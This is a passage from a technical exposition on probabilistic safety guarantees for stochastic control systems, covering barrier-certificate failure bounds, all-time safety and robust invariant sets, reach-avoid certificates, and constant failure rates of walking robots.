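The bound also loses accuracy in how it treats runs that have already failed. A failed run must stay failed, but the formula for κ ≥ 0 lets the controller pull a crashed drone back to safety. For the drone with B = x², where the controller's pull was α = 4 and the noise term was β = 0.01, the formula would give a failure bound of about 0.0133 at every horizon. This bound cannot be right because unbounded gusts eventually drive the drone into a wall. Older methods prevent this error by restricting the parameters. For the drone, this means replacing α = 4 with about 1.01, which gives up nearly all of the pull.

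Chen and colleagues replace the restriction on the parameters with a direct check that the formula gives at least 1 at every unsafe state. This must hold for every number of remaining steps. The formula only rises or only falls as that number changes, so checking the two ends of the horizon is enough.

The test system starts at −0.9 and multiplies its state at each step by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5. Its exact failure probability over 50 steps is 0.2321. The search covered polynomials of degree 6 at eleven preset values of α. The best older bound of the c-martingale type was 0.5903 and the best new one was 0.5891, an improvement of 0.0012. But the new method is less sensitive to the choice of α. At α = 1.01, the older bound worsens to 0.7428, while the new one is 0.5915.

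All these bounds are at least two and a half times the exact value, and hardly any of that excess reflects real growth over time. A first factor below −1.11 takes the state out of the safe set at step 1. This has a probability of 0.194 and accounts for more than four fifths of all failures. Most surviving runs then shrink towards zero, where the noise shrinks with them. The hand-chosen barrier |x|⁵·² makes use of this. Its average is multiplied by 0.997 at each step, so it needs no slack and gives a bound of 0.9⁵·² ≈ 0.578 at every horizon, slightly better than the best computed bound for 50 steps.

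The other test was a 20-step random walk that started within 0.1 of the centre, with steps of standard deviation 0.1. The new condition brought no real gain. The c-martingale bound was 0.21, which is what x² gives by hand (0.01 + 20 × 0.01), and the best bound from any method was 0.19. A random-walk estimate puts the true failure probability at about 4%, so the bounds were not tight, although Chen and colleagues explain the result by saying that there is not always room for improvement when existing bounds are already quite tight. With polynomials of degree 4, neither condition could get closer.

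For reach-avoid probabilities, the certificate must give a lower bound on the probability of success, and this bound again improves slowly as the degree increases. The exact probability for the random-factor system is 0.7708. The new certificates give bounds of 0.2027 at degree 2 and 0.6080 at degree 14, compared with 0.1591 and 0.5732 for the earlier method.

### Using the spread of the noise

Freedman's inequality makes the benefit of a steep barrier available without a search for one. Its proof feeds the process through an exponential function and then applies the same stopping argument as Ville's inequality. In exchange it needs two facts about the noise. Let h be a safety function that is positive at safe states and whose expected value falls by at most c per step. In one step, h must never land more than δ below its expected value, and its variance must be at most σ². Write

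m = (h(x(0)) − cT)/δ and v = σ²T/δ²

for the remaining margin and the accumulated variance. Cosner and colleagues prove that, as long as m is not negative, the failure probability over T steps is at most

(v/(m + v))^(m + v) · eᵐ.

Suppose h starts at 5 and can never exceed 10, with c = 0, δ = 1 and σ = 0.1. Ville's inequality gives a failure bound of 0.5 at every horizon, because it uses only the fact that h starts at half its maximum. Freedman's gives 0.003 at 100 steps and 0.10 at 400. Freedman's bound grows faster than the horizon here because a process made of small steps needs time to reach the boundary. Cosner and colleagues also prove that Freedman's bound is at least as good as Ville's if v is no larger than m and h(x(0)) − cT is at least about 2.6δ below the maximum of h.

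The inequality does not apply to the drone as modelled, because normally distributed gusts have no maximum size and so no δ exists. To use it, an engineer would first have to truncate the distribution at some gust size and justify that choice.

To see how loose the bound is, Cosner and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional system that keeps 99% of its state at each step and receives a random push of at most 1. They drew the pushes from three different distributions, with 1,000 samples and horizons of up to 400 steps. The bound was visibly higher than the simulated failure frequencies, but much less conservative than a worst-case analysis, which assumes that every push acts at full strength toward failure.

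Cosner and colleagues' larger case is a two-legged robot walking around a circular obstacle. The model's six state variables are the position of the centre of mass, its offset from the standing foot, and its velocity, each in two dimensions. The controller chooses where to place the next foot three times a second, and random disturbances act on position and velocity. Safety is measured by the distance to the obstacle, which has no upper limit, so Ville's inequality does not apply directly, but Freedman's does. They varied the maximum disturbance and how cautious the controller was, ran 5,000 trials, and plotted the simulated failure probabilities beside the bound. The bound rises smoothly as the disturbances grow, whereas the worst-case analysis gives only the earliest time a collision becomes possible.

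Simulation can check a bound only down to a certain size. If 5,000 independent runs produce no failures, the true probability may still be as high as 0.06%, at 95% confidence. That is enough to show that a bound of 0.2 is loose. For the drone in the corridor, we would expect about one crash in 2 × 10¹⁵ runs of 100 steps, so plain simulation could not distinguish 10⁻¹² from 10⁻¹⁶.

Cosner and colleagues used the noise model differently in an earlier experiment, published in 2023. They simulated a four-legged robot on a narrow path, with 50 runs for each of three controllers. The first controller ignored the edges of the path. The second corrected its commands so that the predicted next position would be safe, and the third also allowed for the spread around that prediction. Jensen's inequality explains the difference between the last two. For a safety function that curves downwards, such as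 1 − x², the average safety over all possible next positions is lower than the safety of the average position. For the drone at the centre line, these two values are 0.99 and 1, and the gap of 0.01 equals the slack of the barrier x².

The noise in that experiment represents the difference between a simple model of the robot and a detailed simulation of it. The theorem assumes that disturbances at different steps are drawn independently from one distribution, but modelling errors may not be. Fifty runs are also too few to settle this, since a controller with no failures in 50 runs may still fail almost 6% of the time.

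### Bounding the failure probability from below

A lower bound on the failure probability can show how much of the growth is real, which an upper bound alone cannot, because the closed loop must fail at least as often as the lower bound. Xue and colleagues obtain one by reversing the inequalities in Chen and colleagues' conditions. The resulting conditions do not require a bounded barrier function. Earlier conditions of this kind did, which ruled out every non-constant polynomial on an unbounded state space.

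One example is a random walk that starts at −0.9, takes uniformly distributed steps between −1 and 1, and fails if it becomes positive within 10 steps. The certificate proves a failure probability of at least 0.4859, and simulation gives 0.5206. For a predator-prey model over 50 steps, the proved minimum is 0.1798, compared with 0.1859 in a million simulated runs. An earlier condition proved a minimum of only 0.0555. Most of the failure probability in both examples is therefore provably real, and a better upper bound could not reduce it much. These results needed polynomials of degree 12 and 14. At degree 2, the proved minimum was practically zero.

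### A certificate exists whenever there is a margin

Upper bounds can in principle be arbitrarily close to the true failure probability, at least for continuous-time systems that have a bounded safe set and meet the other conditions of the existence theorem in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*. If the true probability of failure within time T is strictly below ε for every state in a closed and bounded start set, then some polynomial certifies ε as an upper bound.

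The polynomial v(x, t) depends on the state and on the time t still to run. It has to satisfy four conditions, in which L denotes the generator, the expected rate of change that the motion of the state produces:

- ∂v/∂t ≥ Lv everywhere in the safe set
- v ≥ 1 on the boundary of the safe set
- v ≥ 0 when t = 0
- v ≤ ε on the start set when t = T

The true failure probability p(x, t) meets the first condition with equality and equals 1 on the boundary. It would be a perfect certificate if it did not jump at t = 0, from 0 inside the safe set to 1 on the boundary, which no polynomial can reproduce. The proof therefore shifts time forward slightly to smooth out the jump, and adds a tiny positive term so that all four conditions hold strictly. Any polynomial that approximates this function and its derivatives closely enough then satisfies the conditions too. The strict margin below ε leaves room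 for these small changes.

This is consistent with Laurenti and Lahijanian's negative result, which concerns barriers with a single constant slack. A time-varying certificate can track the true probability. If the system description is also polynomial, sum-of-squares programming will find a certificate at some finite degree, but nobody knows that degree in advance.

Two examples in the paper show how quickly the certified bound tightens as the degree rises. In the first, a particle moves at random between −1 and 1 for one unit of time, and its true exit probability is at most 0.634 from anywhere in the start set. (The match with the drone's earlier bound is a coincidence.) The certified bound is 0.8 at degree 4 and 0.7 at degree 8, and reaching 0.66 requires degree 16. In the second, a point spirals inside a disc, with a true probability of at most 0.15. The certified bound is 0.3 at degree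 4, 0.2 at degree 8 and 0.16 at degree 12.

The search grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree 12 in time and two state variables has 455 coefficients, and with six state variables it has 50,388. To certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, a polynomial would have to stay below 10⁻⁹ on the whole start set at t = T and be at least 1 along the whole boundary. The theorem guarantees that such a polynomial exists if the system is safe enough, but both published examples have failure probabilities far above 10⁻⁹ and far above anything a safety engineer would accept.

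## When can a guarantee hold for all time?

When the slack c is zero, the failure bound γ + cT stays at its starting value γ however long the closed loop runs. A slack that shrinks over time can also give an all-time bound, if the sum of all the slacks stays small enough. If the variance of the gusts in the drone's corridor halved at every step, the barrier x² would have slacks of 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, which add up to 0.02. A drone that starts on the centre line would then have a probability of at least 0.98 of never touching a wall. Most weather does not behave like that, and when the noise has the same distribution at every step, an all-time guarantee requires a barrier with no slack. Such a barrier exists whenever the guarantee is true, because the all-time failure probability can serve as one. At every safe state, it equals the average of its values at the next states.

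### The lowest point of the barrier

Suppose a barrier B with zero slack reaches its minimum at a safe state, and that minimum is below 1. The average of B over the possible next states can't exceed the minimum, and B can't be lower than the minimum at any of them. So B equals its minimum at the next state with probability 1, and the same argument applies from there. The states where B is at its minimum therefore form a set of safe states that the closed loop, with probability 1, never leaves.

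This rules out most noisy systems. If gusts can carry the drone out of every region of the corridor, no barrier avoids the problem.

### Noise with no maximum

Cosner and colleagues give an example in which even a perfect controller cannot help. The next state is

x(k+1) = u(k) + w(k),

where w has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the safe set is |x| < 1. The controller can choose any u it likes before the disturbance arrives. The best choice is 0, in the middle of the safe set, and the disturbance is still larger than 1 in one direction or the other with probability 0.317. Every step therefore fails with probability at least 0.317, whatever the controller does. The probability of surviving T steps is at most 0.683ᵀ, which is about 2% at 10 steps and 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ at 100.

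The same reasoning applies to any bounded safe set when the controller has limited strength and unbounded noise is added to the state. The probability of failure at each step is then at least some q > 0, so the chance of surviving T steps is at most (1 − q)ᵀ, which tends to zero as T grows. For the drone with normally distributed gusts, q is the probability that a gust takes it from the centre line into a wall in one step, about 1.5 × 10⁻²³.

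An all-time safety probability of zero therefore doesn't mean that a system is dangerous. The drone and the system that fails almost a third of the time at every step both have an all-time safety probability of zero. But the drone's true failure probability is about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ per step, so at ten steps a second it would fly for about 700 million years on average before touching a wall.

### Noise with a maximum

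Now suppose that no gust moves the drone by more than 0.4 metres. If the drone is within 0.8 metres of the centre line, the controller halves that distance to at most 0.4, and the gust adds at most 0.4, so the drone stays within 0.8 metres. The interval |x| ≤ 0.8 is a robust invariant set, which means that no disturbance within the assumed range can move the state out of it. A drone that starts there never touches a wall. This holds for any distribution of gusts within the range, even if the gusts aren't independent.

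With a maximum gust of 0.6 metres, the drone has no such set. From anywhere in the corridor, four gusts of nearly 0.6 metres in the same direction push it into a wall. If gusts are independent and ones this large in that direction have positive probability, four will eventually occur in a row.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that no other case is possible under these assumptions:

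- The safe set is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- The next state is a continuous function of the present state and the disturbance.
- The disturbances are independent and come from one distribution on a compact set.
- This distribution has full support: every neighbourhood of every point in the disturbance set has positive probability, however small.

Under these conditions, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from at least one initial state if and only if the safe set contains a nonempty robust invariant set.

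One direction is immediate, since a run that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. For the other, let A(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x. The compactness and continuity assumptions ensure that A reaches a maximum m at some safe state. Suppose m is positive. At a state where A equals m, the average of A over the next states is also m. Since A never exceeds m, the next state is safe and has value m with probability 1. This is the lowest-point argument applied to 1 − A. The states with value m therefore form a set that the closed loop leaves with probability 0, so m must be 1.

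Because the disturbances have full support, a state that leaves this set with probability 0 cannot leave it under any disturbance in the range. If one disturbance could carry the state out, then by continuity so could all sufficiently similar ones, and the probability of leaving would be positive. Wu and colleagues credit Tkachev and Abate (2014) with the earlier version, about sets that a process leaves with probability 0. The stronger version is more practical because an engineer can look for a robust invariant set knowing only the range of the disturbances, not their distribution.

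The proof also shows that the best starting state has an all-time safety probability of either 0 or 1. An all-time probability of 0.99 can occur only at a state from which the system might fail before it settles into a safer region.

Under the theorem, the answer depends entirely on the largest possible disturbance, which is hard to know. The limit of 0.4 metres is four standard deviations of the drone's original gusts. Normally distributed gusts exceed that about once in 16,000, or every 26 minutes at ten gusts a second. Cutting off the distribution there raises the all-time safety probability from 0 to 1 but barely changes the drone's behaviour over any real flight.

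### Starting outside the invariant set

Once inside a robust invariant set, the state must stay there even under the worst disturbance at every step, so the set may cover only a small part of the safe set. Wu and colleagues extend the guarantee to more starting states by bounding the probability of safely reaching the invariant set, after which the state remains safe for all time.

Their method uses two polynomials. One marks out the invariant set: it is negative at unsafe states, and if it is nonnegative now, it stays nonnegative after every disturbance in the range. The other must grow by a fixed factor at each step until the state reaches the invariant set. It has a maximum, so it can grow for at most some number of steps K. The method checks the growth condition only for a finite sample of disturbances. With enough samples, the condition fails at any one step with probability at most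 ε, and the all-time safety probability is at least

(1 − ε)ᴷ.

The sample might be unrepresentative, so this bound holds only with a chosen level of confidence, which was 99.9% in the experiments. ("PAC" in the paper's title stands for "probably approximately correct".) K counts only the steps needed to reach the invariant set and doesn't increase with the length of the run, so it isn't a horizon.

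In one example, the safe set is a disc of radius 1. Each step multiplies the state's distance r from the centre by the absolute value of 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. When r² is at most 0.1, this factor is at most 1, so the state cannot move outwards. The states that meet this condition form the largest robust invariant set, a smaller disc that covers 10% of the safe area. With ε = 0.03, the method certifies about 87% of the area, at levels that depend on the starting point. For a state that starts at a distance of 0.45, the bound is 0.97² = 0.9409 for all time. A finite-time method from the same group gives a bound of 0.97ᵀ over T steps, which falls below 0.05 by step 100.

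The all-time bound is still far from tight. The disturbances in this example have a standard deviation of 0.07. Even from the edge of the disc, the state leaves only if d exceeds about 0.36, which has a probability of roughly one in ten million. Yet the certified value for some states farther in is only 0.63. This gap is largely due to finite sampling. For a polynomial with 15 coefficients, the paper's formula requires about 1,500 samples at ε = 0.03 and about 46 million at ε = 10⁻⁶.

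In all nine systems that Wu and colleagues tested, the region with an all-time bound of at least 0.8 was larger than the region that worst-case methods could certify. For a system with six state variables, the invariant set covered 6.5% of the safe set, while the region with a bound of at least 0.8 covered 19% and the region with a bound of at least 0.5 covered 73%.

### Noise that vanishes at the equilibrium

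A robust invariant set can be a single point. Suppose the gusts in the corridor grow with the drone's distance from the centre line, so that

x(k+1) = (0.5 + w(k))x(k),

where w is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. At x = 0 the noise has no effect, and the drone stays there forever. Everywhere else a large enough gust can still throw it into a wall, because w has no maximum.

The barrier x⁴ has zero slack for this drone. The barrier's average value after one step is 0.625 times its present value, so it falls on average everywhere except at 0. A drone that starts 0.1 metres from the centre line has γ = 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so its probability of ever touching a wall is at most 0.0001. Although the state may never reach 0 exactly, it shrinks towards 0 and the noise shrinks with it. The system with random factors between −1.5 and 0.5 has the same property.

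This kind of noise is realistic for some systems. Random variation in birth rates cannot revive an extinct population, and a motor whose errors are proportional to its commands makes no error at rest. The assumption is false for a drone in ordinary wind.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) assumes that both the drift and the noise vanish at the equilibrium of a continuous-time system, and uses a neural network as the certificate V. The method treats reaching a target safely and staying there afterwards as separate events, using four levels of V. If V is at most 20 at the start and at least 2,000 at unsafe states, the state reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 20/2,000 = 0.99. If the target also contains every state where V is at most 10, and V falls on average until it reaches 1, the paper gives a probability of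 at least 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 of staying in the target.

The paper's conditions don't require V to decrease on average when it is below the innermost level, which is 1 in this example, so they don't fully justify the claim about staying forever. Below that level the controller could keep pushing the state outwards, and each new rise from 1 would bring another chance of reaching 10. For the 0.9 probability to hold for all time, V must also not increase on average below that level. A system can meet this extra condition if its noise vanishes at the equilibrium.

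### A safe set with no far end

The lowest-point argument does not apply if the barrier has no lowest point, which can happen when the safe set is unbounded. Consider a walk that starts at 10, moves up by 1 with probability 0.6 and down by 1 with probability 0.4, and fails if it reaches 0. The state might be an insurance company's reserves or the distance to a vehicle that is gradually falling behind.

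Take B(x) = (2/3)ˣ, which equals 1 at the unsafe level and falls towards 0 as x grows without ever reaching it. Its expected next value is

0.6 × (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3)ˣ × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)ˣ.

The slack is zero, so the probability of ever failing is at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. For this walk, the bound is exact. B ends at 1 in runs that fail and tends to 0 in runs that never fail, because those runs drift up without limit. The average of B stays at its starting value of (2/3)¹⁰, so the fraction of runs that fail must also be (2/3)¹⁰.

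The walk has no invariant set, since enough downward steps in a row lead to failure from any height. It stays safe because each upward step makes later failure less likely. Capping the height removes this protection. For example, if the state is the charge of a battery that is full at 20, upward steps at 20 have no effect, so the safe set is finite and the theorem applies. The battery then eventually runs flat with probability 1, after about 49,000 steps on average. An all-time guarantee based on upward drift therefore requires a quantity that can grow without limit, and few physical quantities can do so.

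### Certificates that end at a target

Many tasks have a natural end, such as a landing or a parking manoeuvre. For these, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a continuous function V of the state that meets four conditions for a chosen probability p below 1:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
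- V(x) ≤ 1 for every x in the start set
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe x
- the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0, at every x outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p)

The closed loop then reaches the target without first becoming unsafe with probability at least p, and the result has no time limit.

The proof stops the process when V reaches 1/(1 − p) or the state reaches the target, and sets V to 0 if the target comes first. By Ville's inequality, V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. The run cannot continue forever, because V starts at 1 or less, decreases by at least ε per step on average and cannot become negative. The expected number of steps before the run stops is therefore at most 1/ε.

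The fourth condition doesn't apply inside the target, so the lowest point of V can lie there. For example, the original drone with normally distributed gusts cannot have an all-time safety guarantee, but it can have a guarantee of reaching a target safely. Suppose it starts half a metre from the centre line, and the target is every position within 0.25 metres of that line. The steep barrier exp(30(x² − 1)) falls on average everywhere outside this target, and its starting value is e⁻²²·⁵. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, the drone reaches the target before it touches a wall. The certificate gives no protection after that, and continuing gusts can still push the drone into a wall.

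Žikelić and colleagues represent both the controller and V as neural networks. A learner adjusts the networks to meet the conditions, and a verifier checks them on a grid of states. The verifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply a function can change, to cover the states between grid points. If the check fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed, and the learner adjusts the networks again. The highest probabilities that passed were 93.3% for a linear system with two state variables, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task.

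The learning process often changes the controller too. In a second experiment, which started with briefly trained controllers, the search for a certificate failed on all three tasks when the controller was fixed. When the learner could also adjust the controller, it reached 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The guarantee applies to the resulting controller, so an engineer cannot transfer it to the original one.

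High probabilities are difficult because of the third condition. For p = 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 on the start set to a million at unsafe states. Such a steep function has a large Lipschitz constant, and the verifier needs an extremely fine grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The logarithm, L, has to rise only from 0 to ln(1,000,000), which is about 13.8. The condition on the expected decrease becomes

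ln E[exp(L(x(k+1))) | x(k) = x] ≤ L(x) − ε.

The exponential of L is then a reach-avoid supermartingale of the original kind, so the theorem doesn't change. In a worked case with p = 0.9999, the logarithmic form allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. The drone's steep barrier is also the exponential of a gentle function, 30(x² − 1).

Together with tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constants, this allowed Badings and colleagues to verify 99.9999% on all four of their tasks with two state variables, in average times of 42 to 175 seconds. Their version of the earlier method did not get beyond 99.9% on any of these tasks within 30 minutes, and it could not verify even 80% on the hardest. The new method did less well with more state variables. With three, it verified 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on another. With four, it verified 99.99% in only 5 of 10 attempts, each with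 a limit of 90 minutes.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds similar certificates for continuous-time systems. It puts the conditions directly into the training objective, so a training loss of zero proves the certificate valid. This works with up to five state variables. A second method, based on sampled states, handles at least ten, but the conditions may not hold in a small region of the state space, and the guarantee is valid only if they do.

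A verified reach-avoid probability of 99.9999% limits the failure probability to one in a million per attempt. The warehouse robot makes 300 certified turns an hour, so it would have at most 0.0003 expected failures per hour during turns, if each turn begins in the start set. Extending the certificate to all time would require an empty target. Then ε would have to be zero, because a nonnegative function cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever. The fourth condition would again become the zero-slack condition, with the same difficulty at the function's lowest point.

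### An all-time bound has no hourly rate

An all-time bound limits the total risk from one start. Since the survival function never falls below 1 − γ, the average failure rate over the first t hours is at most

−ln(1 − γ)/t,

which tends to zero as t grows. For the upward-drifting walk, this gives 0.017 per hour over the first hour, 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 1,000 hours and 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ over the first 100,000. All three figures describe the same walk with the same risk. An engineer who divided the bound by the operating time could meet any target simply by choosing a long enough time.

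The long-run average also does not show when the failures occur. If the walk takes one step per second, the runs that fail do so after 50 seconds on average, and more than 99% of them fail within the first five minutes. The average rate over those five minutes is about 0.2 per hour, and afterwards it is close to zero. Of 1,000 such systems, each started once, about 17 will fail, whether they run for a day or for thirty years.

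A robust invariant set guarantees zero total risk, and therefore a zero failure rate, as long as the disturbances stay within the assumed range. Any failure then requires at least one disturbance outside that range, so the frequency of such disturbances is a valid upper bound on the hourly failure rate. For the drone with a limit of 0.4 metres, this bound is about 2.3 per hour, the rate at which the original normal distribution produces gusts above the limit. The drone's true failure rate under that distribution is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ per hour, because a gust slightly over the limit almost never takes it near a wall.

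## When does a closed loop have a constant failure rate?

The figure of 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ failures per hour for the drone in the corridor is based on the assumption that its hazard rate is the same in every hour of flight. The assumption is sound for this drone because the controller halves the distance from the centre line at each step. After ten steps, starting half a metre off the line shifts the drone's average position by less than a millimetre. From then on, the drone's likely position barely depends on how long it has been flying, and failures are so rare that practically every flight lasts at least ten steps.

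Other closed loops settle to a constant hazard rate if their starting state soon stops affecting their behavior and they rarely fail. For a system with finitely many states, the rate can be calculated from an eigenvalue of a matrix.

### The distribution that survivors keep

Suppose a closed loop has finitely many working states and one failed state, which it never leaves. Let Q be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from working state i to working state j in one step. Row i sums to less than 1 if the loop can fail from state i at the next step.

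A quasi-stationary distribution μ gives each working state a probability in such a way that survivors keep the same distribution. If the state has distribution μ now and the loop survives the next step, the state has distribution μ again. In symbols,

μQ = λμ

for some number λ. The entries of μ add up to 1, so the entries on the right add up to λ. Those on the left add up to the probability of still being in a working state one step later. The loop therefore survives the step with probability λ and fails with probability 1 − λ. Since the survivors again have distribution μ, the same holds at every later step:

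P(no failure in n steps) = λⁿ

The hazard rate is then exactly 1 − λ per step at every age.

By the equation, λ is an eigenvalue of Q, and the Perron–Frobenius theorem shows that it is the largest in magnitude. Méléard and Villemonais (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, credit Darroch and Seneta with applying this theorem to processes that eventually stop. The theorem requires a single number of steps in which the loop can get from any working state to any other. There is then only one quasi-stationary distribution, and the distribution of a surviving loop's state converges to it wherever the loop starts.

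The probability that a loop starting in state i survives n steps is approximately hᵢλⁿ. The error shrinks roughly like |λ′|ⁿ, where λ′ is the eigenvalue of Q with the second-largest magnitude. Once the error is negligible, each further step multiplies the survival probability by λ, whatever the starting state. The starting state still affects the total risk through the constant hᵢ, which is below 1 for states that are riskier than average.

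*Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) proves that when a loop starts in μ and can fail in several ways, the kind of failure is independent of when it happens. For example, if 30% of early failures are collisions, 30% of late failures are too.

### A chain with three states

Consider a robot that is nominal, degraded or failed. At each step, a nominal robot stays nominal with probability 0.99 and becomes degraded with probability 0.01. A degraded robot recovers with probability 0.50, stays degraded with probability 0.49 and fails with probability 0.01. The rows of Q are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.49), and its eigenvalues solve

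λ² − 1.48λ + 0.4801 = 0.

The solutions are 0.99981 and 0.48019, so the long-run failure rate is 1.92 × 10⁻⁴ per step, or one failure in about 5,200 steps. In the quasi-stationary distribution the robot is degraded 1.92% of the time. Only a degraded robot can fail, and it does so with probability 0.01 per step, so multiplying 0.0192 by 0.01 gives the same rate.

A robot that starts degraded has a hazard of 0.01 at the first step, 0.005 at the second and 0.0025 at the third. By the tenth step the hazard is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, within 10% of its final value. A robot that starts nominal can't fail at the first step, and its hazard approaches the same value from below. The table gives the average rate as −ln S/T, where S is the probability of surviving T steps.

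| Steps | Failure probability from nominal | Average rate per step | Failure probability from degraded | Average rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0016 | 1.55 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.021 | 2.10 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 0.019 | 1.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.038 | 3.83 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.175 | 1.92 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.191 | 2.11 × 10⁻⁴ |

A 100-step certificate that covers both starting states can't give a failure bound below 0.038. Dividing that by 100 gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ per step, about twice the long-run rate. The excess comes from the one-time risk of starting degraded. A robot that starts degraded fails before it first recovers with probability 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, which is as much risk as 100 steps of ordinary operation.

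*Strong times and first hitting* (Manzo and Scoppola, 2016) describes the effect of the starting state as a shift in time. The survival probability after n steps is close to λ^(n + δ), where δ depends on the starting state. Here δ is about 99 for the degraded start and −2 for the nominal one, so 100 steps from the degraded state carry about the same risk as 199 ordinary steps.

The worst-start figure is at least conservative, because the long-run failure probability over 100 steps is an average over the starting states, weighted by μ, which can't exceed the worst case. This argument fails if the start set leaves out some working states. A certificate for the nominal start alone could correctly give 0.0187 over 100 steps, but the resulting rate of 1.87 × 10⁻⁴ would be slightly too low.

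### How quickly must the loop forget?

The constant rate describes most of a loop's life only if mixing, the process of forgetting the start, is much faster than failure:

1 − λ ≪ 1 − |λ′|

In *First Passage Value*, Saglam and Byl (2014) divide the left side by the right and call the result the memory constant. For the three-state robot, it is 0.00037.

Saglam and Byl give the example of a traveller who moves at random between eight European cities until reaching Istanbul. The memory constant is 0.37, and the average journey ranges from about 1.3 days for a start in Athens to 10.7 days for a start in Madrid, so no single rate describes the journey well. They then give Paris a population of a billion, which keeps the traveller there most of the time. The memory constant falls to 0.00012, and the average journey from most cities is close to 10,800 days. But a small memory constant doesn't make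 every start safe. The average from Kiev is only 2,121 days, because about four in five travellers who start there go to Istanbul without passing through Berlin.

A closed loop that mixes slowly still has a constant failure rate if all its working states are equally risky. In an example from Méléard and Villemonais, a population fluctuates at random until a catastrophe wipes it out, and the catastrophe is equally likely at every population size. When catastrophes are frequent, almost no population survives long enough to approach the quasi-stationary distribution, but the hazard rate is constant from the start.

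For some processes there is an explicit limit on the error. Berestycki, Hermon and Teyssier (2026), in *Stationary hitting times on vertex-transitive graphs*, restate a theorem by Aldous and Brown about reversible processes in continuous time, whose long-run behaviour looks statistically the same forwards and backwards. Suppose the process starts in the long-run distribution it would have if it carried on after failures. Its survival function is then below the exponential curve by at most the fraction

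relaxation time / mean time to failure

at every time, where the relaxation time measures how long the process takes to forget its start. If failures take a million relaxation times on average, the error is at most one part in a million. A walking robot is not reversible, since a film of it played backwards looks different. Manzo and Scoppola's result doesn't need reversibility, but its error terms are harder to calculate.

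### Walking robots on rough ground

In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) calculated such rates for simple walking models. Metastable behaviour lasts a long time but is certain to end, in this case with a fall. They measure stability by the mean first-passage time, the average number of steps before the fall, which is close to 1/(1 − λ) when mixing is fast.

The simplest model is a rimless wheel, a hub with eight spokes that rolls downhill from one spoke to the next. Its state is its speed when the supporting spoke is vertical, and it fails if it is too slow to get over the next spoke. Byl and Tedrake divided the speeds into 250 values and drew a new ground slope at each step, with a mean of 8° and a standard deviation of 1.5°. The leading eigenvalue was 0.999998446, which corresponds to about 643,600 steps before failure. The next eigenvalue was about 0.5, so the remaining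 effect of the initial condition roughly halved at each step. The mean first-passage time was almost the same for every starting speed.

The second model, the compass gait, has two rigid legs joined at the hip and walks down a 4° slope without a motor. When the slope varied with a standard deviation of 0.5°, it took an average of about 180,000 steps before falling. For 1°, the paper gives 390 steps in one caption and about 20 in another. Byl and Tedrake's simulations of the same design, in *Stability of passive dynamic walking on uneven terrain*, gave between 110 and 150 steps at 1° and about 8 at 2°. Even if the 390-step figure is correct, doubling the standard deviation from 0.5° to 1° raises the failure rate per step by a factor of more than 400, so a failure rate for a walking robot means little without a description of the ground.

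The walker's design matters just as much. A compass walker with a different mass distribution lasted only about 20 steps at 0.5°. The starting state matters too, because a walker that starts too far from its normal gait falls within a few steps.

Byl and Tedrake also added a hip motor and a push from the trailing foot, and searched for the controller with the longest mean first-passage time. On ground where the change in height from step to step had a standard deviation of 1 cm, a controller given only these statistics lasted about 76 steps, while one also given the height of the next step lasted about 12,000.

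### Learned gaits

Dividing every state variable into a grid is impractical for more complicated robots. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, instead built a mesh of only the states the robot reaches. They simulated one gait cycle from a known state for each possible push, and added the resulting state to the mesh if it was far enough from all the others. They repeated this until no new states appeared, then calculated the leading eigenvalue.

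Talele and Byl used reinforcement learning to train two neural networks to control a simulated robot with a torso, two hips and two knees. They trained the first without pushes and the second to withstand them. In the test, the robot had a 60% chance of a brief 1,000-newton push in each gait cycle. The first network lasted about 32 cycles on average and the second about 10,467.

The second network's failure rate depended strongly on when the pushes came. With a 2% chance per cycle of a push, drawn from a wider range, it lasted about 4,900 cycles. Without the pushes in the first tenth of a second of a cycle, it lasted about 958,000 cycles. At half a second per cycle, that is about 1.5 falls per hour with those early pushes and one fall in 133 hours without them.

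The failure rate under several disturbances also isn't simply the sum of the rates under each one. In the model, the robot never fell when it received only forward pushes of 600 newtons or only backward ones, so those two rates add up to zero. When both kinds occurred, with the same total chance of a push, it fell once in about 32,260 cycles, because a forward push can leave the robot unable to recover from a backward one.

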